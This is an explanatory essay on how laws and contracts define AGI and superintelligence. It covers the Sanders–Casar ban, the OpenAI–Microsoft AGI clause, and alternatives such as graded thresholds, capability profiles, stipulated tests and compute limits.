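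The second part of the definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This is a test of peak performance, since a system could meet it while being bad at most other things. Including both parts is sensible if the aim is to prevent catastrophe, because a definition based on breadth alone would allow an extremely dangerous narrow system. But the second part is even harder to test, since nobody can safely run an experiment that would settle whether a system meets it.

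The bill also bans "precursor" traits, meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) criticises this provision. The bill lists six precursors and would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research. Whether the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" is debatable. But the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their account the ban would cover models already in use.

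Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A person is reckless, roughly, when they knowingly ignore a serious risk. If the definition is vague, every developer near the line knows that a court might decide their model crossed it, so the law would discourage work well short of superintelligence. Supporters could reasonably see that as an advantage, because if crossing the line might be irreversible, it is better for developers to stop early. But people could face prison without having been able to tell beforehand what was forbidden, and US courts can strike down criminal laws for that reason.

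Similar definitions will probably keep appearing. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) was a priority for the next Congress. However, the September bill uses that term only once and never defines it. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, written by the campaign group ControlAI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills introduced by individual members rather than the government very rarely become law.

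Contracts raise the same problem. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. The reported test of $100 billion in profits was precise, but a company could pass it with a popular product that was nowhere near general. Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until it did. This took the final decision away from OpenAI, which stood to gain from declaring AGI, but it did not settle which definition the experts should use. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again, so that the payments run until 2030 whatever OpenAI's technology can do. Both companies can apply that deadline without agreeing on what counts as AGI.

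### Several thresholds, published profiles and stipulated tests

One remedy is to use several thresholds, as the Levels of AGI framework does. Each threshold is still vague, and a system can be on the border between Competent and Expert just as it can be on the border of AGI, but less depends on any one of them. If a law required reporting at one level, outside testing at the next and a licence at the one above, misjudging a borderline system would mean some paperwork or a delay for its developer. The same mistake is far more serious when a single threshold determines whether the developer faces no restrictions or goes to prison. Graded rules therefore suit regulation well, but they are less suitable for an outright ban, which needs a single line.

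Another remedy is to publish the whole capability profile and let readers apply their own definitions. Someone who thinks memory should count for more can change the weights that Hendrycks and colleagues chose and recalculate. This suits forecasters and researchers, because two people who disagree about the label can still check whether they disagree about any score. It works only if somebody has run the tests, and the gaps in the AGI Society's comparison show that this often hasn't happened. A judge given a profile would also still have to decide whether the system meets the legal threshold.

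A stipulated test gives a verdict because the parties agree in advance on the tasks, the human baseline, the tools and budget, the pass mark and the graders. Metaculus questions work like this, and the method is probably the best available for bets and contracts. Its weakness is that a fixed test gradually stops measuring what it was meant to measure. Developers train for it, or the field moves on, and passing it no longer impresses anyone. Musser recalls that before the present race to claim AGI, researchers kept redrawing the boundary after each advance so that machines stayed outside it. A test fixed in advance at least prevents people from moving the line after they have seen the result.

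Keeping a test's content secret reduces the drift. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge can design any experience for the AI and for a human participant, without revealing it to either beforehand. This measures generality better than a known set of questions. But the result depends more on the judge, so a contract would have to specify how to choose one.

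Legislators can instead regulate something easier to measure, such as the number of operations used to train a system. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Congress Docket describes an American bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Developers can calculate this number before training begins, so they need not break the law by accident. But the number doesn't measure what a model can do. If Sam McCandlish's remark about Anthropic's training runs is right, the higher threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. A way to revise the threshold therefore matters at least as much as its initial value. The 2025 bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which takes effect if Congress approves it.

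For dangerous abilities, a law could name the ability and set a numerical threshold. Instead of "greatly accelerate", it could use "at least double", as Anthropic's own safety policy does. That would remove the vagueness, but nobody could be sure whether Anthropic had met the threshold, because METR's confidence interval for the company's speed-up included values both above and below two. The law would also have to specify who makes the measurement and which end of the interval counts. A rule meant to prevent disasters might apply as soon as the upper end passes two, while a criminal court should require the lower end to pass two.
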